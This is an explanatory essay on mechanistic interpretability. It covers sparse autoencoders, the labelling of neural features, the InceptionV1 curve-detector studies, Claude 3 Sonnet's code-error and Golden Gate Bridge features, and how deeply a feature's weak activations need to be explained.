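# How deeply a neural feature must be interpreted, and how that depends on the purpose

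## What is a neural feature, and what does it mean to interpret one?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Training sets the weights used in these computations, but nobody decides in advance what each activation should represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterwards. They break a network into parts, describe what each part does and then test the descriptions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares these three steps to taking apart an engine.

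Researchers now focus mostly on features, which are units inside the network that become active when the input contains some pattern. They give features short labels, such as "Golden Gate Bridge". A feature's behaviour is usually more complicated than its label, so anyone who wants to rely on the label must first decide how closely to examine the feature.

The word "feature" has no satisfactory formal definition, as Sharkey and colleagues admit. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses it for a property of the input that a model represents, such as past tense or sentiment. Elsewhere it means the unit in the network that responds to the property. It helps to keep "feature" for the unit and "concept" for the property, because a label is wrong when the unit does not respond to the property the label names.

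### Neurons and directions

The single neuron is the obvious candidate for a unit to interpret. In a language model, a neuron is one position in the intermediate layer of a feed-forward block, the part of the network that processes each token (a word or a fragment of one) separately. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count a neuron as active when its value is positive. Some neurons have one recognisable role, but many do not. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web-server requests and Korean text. Such neurons, called polysemantic, are awkward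 to label and even harder to reason about in combination. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the one connection between them is effectively 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept has its own direction, meaning its own weighted combination of neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at a time, because the combinations then seldom interfere.

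Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron has more than one meaning. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy case with a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts perfectly there but has to guess among three tokens in the other contexts. Its average loss, the penalty for poor predictions, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though nothing is in superposition.

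The standard tool for recovering directions from a network is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small two-layer network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to study. Its first layer, the encoder, computes the activation of each feature i:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here x is the model's list of activations at some layer for a given token, w_i is a list of weights of the same length, and b_i is a single number. The dot product w_i · x is large when x points in the direction of w_i. Adding b_i in effect sets a threshold, because ReLU then replaces any negative value with zero. If b_i is −2, for example, a dot product of 3.1 gives an activation of 1.1, and a dot product of 1.4 gives zero.

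The decoder approximately reconstructs x from the feature activations. It has one direction per feature, multiplies each direction by that feature's activation, and adds the results and a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total feature activation, so most features are at zero on most tokens.

Bricken and colleagues focused on an SAE that decomposed 512 neurons into 4,096 features. Less than eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token. A random sample of 100 features was considerably easier to interpret than a random sample of 100 neurons.

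The decomposition is approximate. Those SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-feature dictionary, and the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. When a feature behaves oddly, the cause may therefore be the SAE rather than the model.

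### How a feature gets its label

To label a feature, a researcher runs a large collection of texts through the model, records how strongly the feature responds to each, and reads the texts with the strongest responses. Templeton and colleagues drew their examples from the top 20. If nearly all of the top texts discuss neuroscience, the researcher might label the feature "brain sciences".

Language models can also write the labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 in this way. To score each label, OpenAI gave GPT-4 only the label and a text and had it predict the neuron's activation on each token. Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly. Automated labelling has since become the norm for SAE features, which are too numerous for people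 to read one by one. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built an open-source pipeline for it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). The selection of examples has also become broader. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model is given up to ten top examples plus five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activations.

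Top examples alone are weak evidence of what a feature represents, partly because people tend to find the concepts they already have in mind. In one experiment that Sharkey and colleagues recount, annotators gave the same direction in the language model BERT very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Even arbitrarily chosen directions often yield top examples with a plausible common theme. A label based only on top examples is therefore a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that their field has too often treated such hypotheses as conclusions.

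### Specificity, sensitivity, ablation and steering

Specificity is one of two measures of how well a label fits the inputs. It is how reliably the labelled concept is present when the feature is active. For example, Bricken and colleagues examined a feature labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

Sensitivity is how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. The Arabic feature does less well on this measure. In a random sample of text, it was inactive on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic counterpart of "the", and another feature was active in exactly those places. A feature that responded only to a single Arabic word would have perfect specificity and almost no sensitivity.

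The top examples don't show a feature's sensitivity, because they include only cases where the feature responded. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) therefore tested features on new texts, which a language model wrote to resemble each feature's activating examples. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of their new texts.

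Ablation and steering instead test how a feature affects the model's output. Ablating a feature means setting its activation to zero and seeing what changes. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. Steering with a feature means setting its activation to a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to errors in code. When they held it at a high value while the model processed a bug-free program, the model produced an error message.

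Unlike reading more examples, experiments like these can test whether the model uses a feature. An SAE learns only from the model's activations, not its outputs, so a feature could in principle capture a regularity in the text that the model does not use.

### Five levels of depth

Interpretations of a feature can go to very different depths, and five levels are worth telling apart:

1. a label from top examples;
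2. a label tested on new inputs;
3. an account of the whole activation range, weak responses included;
4. the feature's effect on the model's outputs;
5. the circuit that builds the feature and uses it.

The code-error feature shows how much testing can change a label. Templeton and colleagues first noticed it on a Python function with a variable misspelled as "rihgt", an example that fits several labels. The feature also responded to similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not respond to typos in English prose, so it was not a general typo detector. It did respond to division by zero and to invalid inputs in function calls, so "typos in code" was too narrow. They concluded that it responds to a broad variety of errors in code, and added that they had not shown it to cover every kind. Language models can now do this kind of testing themselves. Marin-Llobet and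 Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system that proposes competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them with targeted prompts. They report that it produces sharper labels than a single pass over the examples.

A label that fits a feature's strong activations may not fit its weaker ones. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest activations concern nuclear weapons and whose weaker ones seem to concern international conflict in general. For the Arabic feature, the share of active tokens that are in Arabic script rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active.

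Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for this common pattern. The strength of a response may reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The SAE may have separated neighbouring concepts badly, which is a fault in the SAE rather than in the label. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at weak activations, which is a reason to rewrite it. Both Anthropic teams worry little about the weakest activations because, they argue, strong ones influence the output most. This follows more or less from the arithmetic in a one-layer model, but Bricken and colleagues concede that for larger models it rests on conjecture and heuristic argument.

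Even a complete account of when a feature is active does not explain what the feature does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active on full stops might make a capital letter more likely in the next word, or it might help to count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) splits a label into two claims that need different tests: that the neuron is active on all and only the texts that refer to the concept, and that it plays a causal role in how the model processes that concept. The distinction matters in practice, since Paulo and colleagues found that scoring labels by intervention accounts for some features that the existing input-based scores miss.

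A circuit is a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Describing a feature's circuit means saying which earlier features excite or inhibit it and which later ones depend on it, as Olah and colleagues did for the curve detectors of InceptionV1. The circuit matters because a label without a mechanism describes only a correlation, and OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring label could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test.

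The five levels don't have to be reached in order. Templeton and colleagues went straight from tests on new inputs to steering, and a researcher can ablate a feature without knowing what its weak activations are about.

### Features and correlated concepts

Most features are connected in some way to concepts that their labels leave out. How to handle such a concept depends on which of three relations it has to the feature.

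An activation that doesn't fit a feature's label may still be part of what the feature detects. The Arabic-script feature is active on Farsi and Urdu as well as Arabic, because all three use the script. Someone who had labelled it "Arabic language" would see its activity on Farsi as an impurity, when the label was too narrow.

A label may name something that merely accompanies the feature's concept in the data. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the people holding them. If a feature in such a model responded to those fingers, its top examples would be full of fish, and "fish" would look like a reasonable label even though the feature does not respond to fish.

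It may instead be a second, separate role, as with the neuron that responds to cats and cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether a subtle property shared by cats and cars could explain its responses. They used feature visualisation, which generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the cat and car features had nothing in common.

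If a correlated concept merely accompanies the one a feature represents, the feature should not activate when the correlated concept appears alone. If it does activate, it is harder to decide whether the feature represents one broad concept or two separate ones, because that depends on whether some description covers both without covering much else. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* also includes a Space Shuttle feature that responds weakly to "shuttle" in a text unrelated to space and to "enterprise" in the name of the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. The feature may have a second role that concerns words rather than spacecraft, or the SAE may have mixed in a little of something else, and a few examples are not enough to tell which.

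How deeply a feature must be interpreted depends on the purpose. If a feature labeled "Space Shuttle" also responds to an aircraft carrier, that hardly matters to someone who wants a rough idea of why a classifier put one news story in the wrong category. It does matter to a claim that the model has a distinct representation of the Space Shuttle. And if someone plans to use a "harmful requests" feature as an alarm, the harmful requests that fail to activate it matter more than any stray response.

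## What does a thorough study of a single feature involve?

The most detailed study of this kind examines ten neurons in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Olah and colleagues outlined the case for these "curve detectors" in 2020. Later that year Nick Cammarata, one of those colleagues, published the full experiments with a team at OpenAI. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) considers the curve detectors probably the best characterised neurons in the network.

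At the time, researchers disagreed about whether neurons in general correspond to anything a person could describe. Most accepted that early layers of an image model contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for ears or faces. Curves lie between these cases. They are also easier to study than most concepts. A program can draw a curve of any orientation and radius, and only a few layers separate the curve detectors from the pixels, so the team could trace their connections back to the input.

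It is easy to show that an image contains a curve when one of these neurons responds strongly. The team wanted to defend four claims that are more open to dispute:

- Causality: the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to occur with curves.
- Generality: it responds to a wide variety of curves, with different radii, colours, brightness and textures.
- Purity: it has no meaningful second role.
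- Family: the neurons respond to the same shape in different orientations, and between them they cover every orientation.

### Curves or clocks?

The team concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in layer 3b), because some experiments took a lot of manual work. Many of the images that activate it most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those images could reasonably have labelled it a clock detector.

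Feature visualisation gave the first evidence against that label. The images it generated for the curve neurons always showed curves, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues regard this as causal evidence, because everything in such an image is there to raise the neuron's activation. But a generated image shows only what the neuron responds to most strongly, and the neuron's weaker responses could follow a different pattern.

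To find out what the neuron was responding to in the clock photographs, the team used attribution, which divides a neuron's activation among the neurons that feed into it. This is simple here because the neuron's value, before the ReLU sets negative values to zero, is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer. For example, an earlier neuron with an activation of 20 adds 10 if its weight is 0.5 and subtracts 10 if its weight is −0.5. The team used these contributions to picture which patterns had raised or lowered the activation at each place in the photograph. The pictures showed that the neuron was responding to curves and that the clocks were incidental.

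### From strong responses to weak ones

Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, and most of those responses are weak. The team sampled images at random from every level of activation, including the negative values that the ReLU later sets to zero. The strongest responses came from clear curves in the neuron's preferred orientation. Weak responses came from curves that were too flat, slightly rotated or otherwise imperfect. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines or images with no arc, and the most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

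Cammarata then labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands of activation, and he sorted them into four groups:

- curves, which had roughly the right orientation and crossed most of the image;
- imperfect curves, which had at least one significant defect;
- opposing curves, which were more than 45 degrees off;
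- unrelated images, which contained no curve.

The groups separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron also responded to many images that Cammarata had classed as unrelated. When the team applied attribution to these images, they found faint curves in many of them. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge, partly because looking at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. The team suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting curves in these cases. That is plausible, but attribution is not a fully independent check. It relies on the responses of neurons in the previous layer, and some of those are simpler curve detectors whose labels also need support.

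Equal sampling also hides how rare strong responses are. When the team weighted the groups by how often each level of activation occurs in ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train InceptionV1, the strong responses became too rare to see on the chart. Most of the images labelled as curves now seemed to fall where the neuron was barely active or inactive. The team blamed this partly on labelling errors. Inactive cases are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more supposed curves than all the strong responses do. For this reason the team did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to show specificity and sensitivity together.

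They used a measure called contribution to expected value instead. A neuron's expected value is its average activation over the dataset, and each level of activation contributes its size multiplied by its probability:

contribution of level a = a × p(a)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 9% of images, 300 on 1%, and zero on the rest. The weak responses contribute 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 to its expected value, and the strong ones contribute 300 × 0.01 = 3. Strong responses are a tenth of the nonzero responses but account for 77% of the expected value. Each activation level's share of the expected value is meant to approximate how much that level affects the rest of the network.

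By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activity of 3b:379. The team considered the measure conservative and attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. The faint curves that Cammarata missed support this explanation, but they don't show how much of the 45% it covers. The measure also weights responses in proportion to their strength, which understates the importance of strong responses in layers of InceptionV1 that pass on only the highest value in each small region. A more direct test would be to remove the weak responses and see how the output changes.

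### Drawn curves and rotated photographs

Photographs are a poor test of how generally the neurons respond to curves, because clear curves are rare in them and nobody has recorded each curve's orientation or radius. The team wrote a program that drew curves and varied both properties in small steps. Some of these drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Each neuron responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations, and the experiments confirmed that colour had little effect.

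The neurons responded to curves with a range of radii, and a curve with a very large radius is almost a straight edge. They also responded somewhat to edges in a narrow band of orientations, so they might have been responding to any shape with the right orientation. To test this, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. The neurons responded weakly when one of the lines matched the slope of the preferred curve, and more strongly when the angle as a whole came closest to that curve. The team then rounded the corner in stages, and each rounder version produced a stronger maximum response than the last. A curve detector would be expected to respond this way, so the response to edges looks like a by-product of detecting curves rather than a second role.

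The drawings also showed that barely noticeable changes in orientation or curvature could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. The team described the detectors as fragile and suspected that less regular changes to the pixels would disturb them even more.

To test the claim that the neurons form a family, the team rotated photographs that activated one of them and recorded the responses of all of them. This produced a tuning curve for each neuron, a method borrowed from neuroscience. Each neuron's response rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, the next neuron's began. However, when the team plotted the responses to drawn curves around a circle, two large gaps appeared at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. The team's partial explanation was that the layer also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond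 to curves in two orientations and help to fill the gaps.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies the same circular plot to features in a newer type of image model, again using drawn curves.

### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

All these experiments concern what activates the neurons, but the weights show how the network produces that behaviour. Olah and colleagues found that the curve detectors in 3b are built mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects a simple curve detector to a full one with the same orientation, and the positive weights form an arc. The full detector therefore activates when short pieces of curve lie along the arc with roughly the right slope at each point. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and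 suppress it.

The weights also provide evidence about purity. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in them that suggested a second cause of activation, although they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. In the next layer, the neurons that rely on the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, as expected if the label is right.

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this account in *Curve Circuits* by building their own curve detectors. They set the weights by hand, without training, based on their understanding of the mechanism. In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah says the reconstruction has hundreds of neurons over five layers, and a small Python program fills in the weights. On drawn curves, the artificial neurons responded much like the learned ones over a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust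 to colour and texture.

It was feasible to set the circuit's roughly 50,000 weights by hand because the curve detectors are close to being rotated copies of one another, as are many of the neurons that feed into them. Someone who understands one curve detector therefore understands most of the family. Few features allow this kind of shortcut.

A successful reconstruction is stronger evidence than another set of examples, but it does not show that the smaller weights in the original have no effect. Olah and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule out a second kind of image that activates the neurons, and claim only that any such images must be rare or produce weaker responses.

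### Months of work, and what it missed

The team expected to understand the curve family in about a week but spent months on it. They first worried that ten neurons were too narrow a subject for a paper, but came to think that a complete investigation would fill a book. They never explained why the detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve. This response might reflect common objects such as spoked wheels and clock faces, or it might be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors.

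Yet the team also said that they had understood the basics at first glance. Feature visualisations and dataset examples take seconds to look up, and in this case they had suggested the right label. The months of work uncovered the mechanism and the fragility and gave the team much better grounds for confidence, but hardly changed the label. The team could be sure that their first impression was right only because they had gone on to test it. They did not study every neuron this closely. Olah said in his talk that they understood about 3,000 of some 10,000 neurons "quite well".

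Four years later, Gorton found curve detectors that the study had missed. Gorton trained SAEs on the early layers of InceptionV1 and tested the SAE features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to orientations that no single neuron responded to. The network had represented those orientations with combinations of neurons.

This analysis also split one of the double curve neurons, 3b:359, mainly into three features: two that each responded to curves in a single orientation and one that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the double feature was a mistake by the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties on total activation. As the penalty increased, the double feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-orientation features rose. This supports the idea that the neuron combines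 two separate curve detectors.

This mainly affects the claim about the family and doesn't overturn the conclusions about 3b:379. More work on the ten neurons would not have revealed the missing detectors, because the study examined neurons one at a time and those detectors were not individual neurons. Gorton's search was also incomplete. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report, and it offers examples rather than a systematic survey. Its SAE for this layer covered only one branch, a group of neurons that share a filter size, and later experiments in the appendix indicate that many features are spread over several branches.

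Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, question whether there is a definite number of curve detectors to find. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they argue that the neurons and the SAE features are both fragments of a single continuous structure. They used a variant of the SAE that groups directions into blocks, so that a feature has several coordinates instead of a single strength. One block was active for curves in every orientation, and its coordinates moved smoothly around a closed loop as the curve rotated.

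Fel and colleagues broke this loop down into waves that repeat a whole number of times in each full turn. The wave that repeats once accounts for 59% of the variation, the one that repeats twice for 18% and the one that repeats three times for 12%. A wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and for the same curve turned 180 degrees. They use this to explain why some families of curve neurons in InceptionV1 respond similarly to both orientations, which earlier researchers had noticed but not explained.

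On this view, the number of curve features that an SAE finds depends on the SAE. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) shows this in a very simple case. SAEs trained on points around a circle can keep improving by dividing the same circle among more features, and the improvement levels off only after dozens of features.

Fel and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that a network's activations are sums of such continuous structures. They gave their block 16 dimensions, many more than a circle needs, and enough waves of this kind can describe any repeating pattern, so they compared their result with a random baseline. Even if they are right, the ten neurons still exist and the hand-built circuit still reproduces much of their behaviour, but the hypothesis would change what counts as a complete description. The 2020 study came close to a complete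 description of 3b:379, which is not the same as a complete description of how the layer represents curves.

### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues examined the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet much more briefly. They rejected the labels "bugs in Python", "typos" and "typos in code" in turn, each time using inputs on which the competing labels predicted different responses. This takes a handful of well-chosen prompts rather than 800 labelled images, because a single clear response can rule out a label that predicts the opposite. It cannot establish that the remaining label is exactly right.

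In their steering experiments, Templeton and colleagues made the model invent an error message for correct code. They also tried the reverse, giving the model code that contained a bug and holding the feature at a large negative value. The model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added the symbol that marks a new line of input in Python, the model rewrote the code without the bug. They caution that this last result is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

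Attribution showed what in the clock photographs activated the curve neuron, while these steering experiments show how the code-error feature affects the output. Steering is much quicker than tracing a circuit, but it reveals little about the mechanism. The negative values are also artificial, since the ReLU in the SAE's encoder keeps feature activations at zero or above. The results show that this direction can change how the model handles bugs, but not how much it contributes in ordinary use.

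The largest difference from the curve study is in generality. Templeton and colleagues leave open whether the feature covers every kind of code error, and they suspect that many other features represent different kinds. A program may therefore contain bugs even when the feature is inactive.

Filling that gap would be harder than it was for curves. Templeton and colleagues had trouble measuring sensitivity in general, because it is difficult to generate text about a concept without introducing a bias. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, and so won't respond to many of the texts written to match the label. The curve team could test every orientation and a wide range of radii to see where the responses stopped, but errors in code can't be ordered along a scale like that, so a tester has to decide which kinds to include.

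## How many related concepts must a feature's label cover?

When researchers sort a feature's examples from the strongest response to the weakest, the subject often changes gradually, from the labelled concept to related ones and then to texts with no obvious connection. Whoever writes the label has to decide how far down this range it should apply.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the largest SAE they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations are also on references to related tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments.

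To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 of the feature's activations from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (it fits cleanly). The strong activations all fitted the label well, and weaker ones fitted it less well. Three other features followed the same pattern, although the team had picked all four for their straightforward labels. One of them responds to transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes, but it also activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use. A label broad enough to cover those instructions, such as "ways through", would no longer suggest trains and ferries.

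The right label depends on why the feature responds weakly to some text. If a weak response means only that the model is less sure the text is about the bridge, the label needs no other concepts. If it means that the text is about something related, the label should include other San Francisco landmarks. If it occurs because the SAE has separated neighbouring concepts badly, the label can leave those concepts out.

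Templeton and colleagues also mention interference, which arises when two features have directions that are not quite at right angles. Suppose a text activates an Alcatraz feature at 10, and that feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the bridge direction. The dot product with the bridge direction is then 3, even if the model is not representing the bridge. The SAE does contain features for Alcatraz and the Presidio, with directions close to the bridge feature's. A weak response to a text about Alcatraz could therefore come from relatedness, poor separation or interference, and more examples of the same kind won't distinguish between these causes.

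Templeton and colleagues think it matters little whether a label covers a feature's weakest activations, since they expect the largest ones to affect the output most. They also found that rounding small activations down to zero can improve specificity without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error. In their best-known steering experiment, they held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. This supports the label but doesn't show what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

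A feature can also respond to related concepts at moderate strength. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, the nuclear-weapons feature responds to international conflict more broadly, such as sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq, at activations between 1.58 and 2.02 on a scale that runs to about 3. The argument for ignoring very weak activations does not apply to activations this strong.

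### How much of the effect comes from the strongest responses?

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, argue that labels should cover the whole activation range. They worked with ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They set its neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how the output changed on each of 50,000 images. (A "neuron" here is a channel that looks for the same pattern everywhere in the image, and they averaged its activation over all positions.) They defined a neuron's impact on an image as

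impact = ½ × (accuracy gained + loss avoided)

The accuracy gained is 1 if the model classifies the image correctly only when the neuron is present, −1 if it does so only when the neuron is absent, and 0 otherwise. They divide this by the number of images that the model gets right. The loss avoided is the amount by which the neuron lowers the loss on that image, divided by the total loss over all images. Top Impact is the share of a neuron's total impact that comes from the images that activate it most strongly:

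TI(β) = sum of |impact| over the top fraction β of images ÷ sum of |impact| over all images

If every image mattered equally, the top 2% of images would have a Top Impact of 2%. The averages for ResNet-50 were higher than that, but still low for the small samples that most labels are based on:

| Most activating images included | All layers | First layer | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
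| 15 images (0.03%) | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| 100 images (0.2%) | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% | 12.4% | 39.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% | 55.2% | 84.6% |

MILAN, an earlier labelling method, bases each label on 15 images. Those images carry about a quarter of one percent of the neuron's effect.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's claim that the largest activations matter most. Each of the top 15 images has nearly nine times the impact of an average image, but there are only 15 of them. Anthropic's claim concerns the effect of a single activation, while Oikarinen and Weng add up the effects of all activations.

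The figures may overstate the importance of weak responses to concepts. Many of the neurons that Oikarinen and Weng describe have a background activation of about 0.4 or 0.5 even when none of the concepts in the label is present. Setting the neuron to zero also removes this background, which can slightly change the output on every image. Replacing the activation with its average, as they do in a later test of their labels, would leave the background in place.

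A neuron's low activations can also reveal a different concept from its high ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided the range of neuron 136, in the last block, into eight equal bands and examined the images in each. Strong activations came from snow and skiing, and weaker ones from dog-like animals. Existing methods found only the snow. The upper bands contain far fewer images than the lower ones, so a label based on the upper bands may describe the neuron's rarer role. No ordinary word covers both snow and dogs, whereas "birds" covers the whole range of neuron 140, which responds to different types of bird at different strengths.

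### Weak activations in language models

Top Impact cannot be carried over directly from image neurons to SAE features. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, and ablating it there changes nothing, so a small fraction of the inputs would account for all of its impact. A fair version would rank only the inputs on which the feature is active. The results would probably differ too, because training pushes an SAE to keep total activation low, which should remove some of the background activity found in ordinary neurons. Oikarinen and Weng say their labelling method would work on SAE features without changes, but they tested it only on neurons in image models.

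More recently, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) examined the weak activations of SAE features in language models without using labels. A person or a language model saw five short texts, four of which activated the same feature with similar strength, and had to pick out the one that did not activate it. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. The human participants, who were the paper's authors, averaged 65% over 56 features from a small language model, and 78% with texts from the top of the activation range. Accuracy was lower for weak activations but remained well above chance, and for the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% even when activations were weak.

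Weak activations of these features therefore often have something in common, though it need not be the concept in the label. Paulo and Belrose tested this by making the intruder a text that activated the same feature with a different strength. If a feature represented one concept that is either present or absent, nobody could find such an intruder except by luck. The language model Llama 3.1 70B picked out a very weak example among four very strong ones 51% of the time. It picked out a strong example among weak ones about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

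Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of the features are not both all-or-nothing and limited to a single meaning. They also found no clear sign of a smooth scale of intensity, which should have made the two directions equally difficult. Texts about the Golden Gate Bridge illustrate a possible reason for the difference in difficulty. A text about Alcatraz stands out among four texts about the bridge. But when a text about the bridge is placed among four texts about assorted landmarks, it is the most typical of the group, so a reader looking for the odd one out would choose a different text.

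Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, tried to remove weak activations by forcing every feature to be either 0 or 1. They mostly used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of part of the model from its input. The average feature became easier to interpret, but the language model made worse predictions with the binary version inserted, so the activation strengths had carried some useful information. The binary version also had more features that were active extremely often, including one that was active on over half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. When the researchers weighted features by how often they were active, the ordinary version was slightly more interpretable. They suspect that the information from weak activations had moved into the very frequent features. If so, weak activations contain information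 that is necessary for the transcoder's accurate predictions, even where people can't interpret it.

Steering experiments raise a separate doubt about labels based on strong examples. Researchers usually steer with a feature at one strength and check that the output fits the label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength. One feature in the small language model Qwen3-1.7B is labeled "AI self-disclaimer", and in its top examples an AI disclaims being human, having feelings, or something similar. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. When the researchers added a moderate amount of the feature's direction, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced the disclaimer. With twice that amount, the disclaimers disappeared.

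The evidence for this switch is limited. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, although a similar switch in Gemma-2-2B, to a voice that spoke as "we", passed all the coherence checks. A search through 50 features in Qwen found no other coherent switches, which the researchers explain by saying that the model's output had already broken down at the strengths where a switch would appear. Even the moderate amount was about a third of the average size of the activations it was added to, so the conditions were artificial. The results do show that a feature's effect at one strength does not reliably predict its effect at another.

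None of these experiments breaks down an SAE feature's effect on the output by activation strength, as Top Impact does for neurons. So the claim that weak SAE activations have little effect still rests mainly on the argument that small values should have small effects. That argument is reasonable for a single activation, but it does not establish the combined effect of thousands.

### Labels as weighted sums

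Oikarinen and Weng propose a label that contains several concepts and gives each a weight. One neuron in the last block of ResNet-50 illustrates the idea. Three earlier methods labelled it "lobster", "hand" and "human hands". Their own label is

2.45 × decapod crustacean + 1.30 × wind instrument + 0.47

Decapod crustaceans include lobsters and crabs. The label predicts an activation of 2.45 + 0.47 = 2.92 for an image that certainly contains a lobster and no wind instrument, 1.77 for a wind instrument alone, and the background of 0.47 for neither. The weights describe both what the neuron responds to and how strongly, so the label doesn't need a separate entry for each part of the activation range.

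They produce these labels in four steps:

1. They make a table that gives the probability that each concept is present in each image. The probabilities come either from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text.
2. They fit a weighted sum of all the concepts to the neuron's activations over the whole range. A penalty keeps most of the weights at or near zero.
3. They build a short label one concept at a time. At each step they try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, refit the sum with each of them, and add the one that most improves the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out images.
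4. They stop when no concept improves this correlation by more than 0.02, or when the label has ten concepts.

They use a tolerance of 0.02 in the last step to decide how many concepts are enough, and they present this value as a choice. A lower tolerance gives longer and more complete labels.

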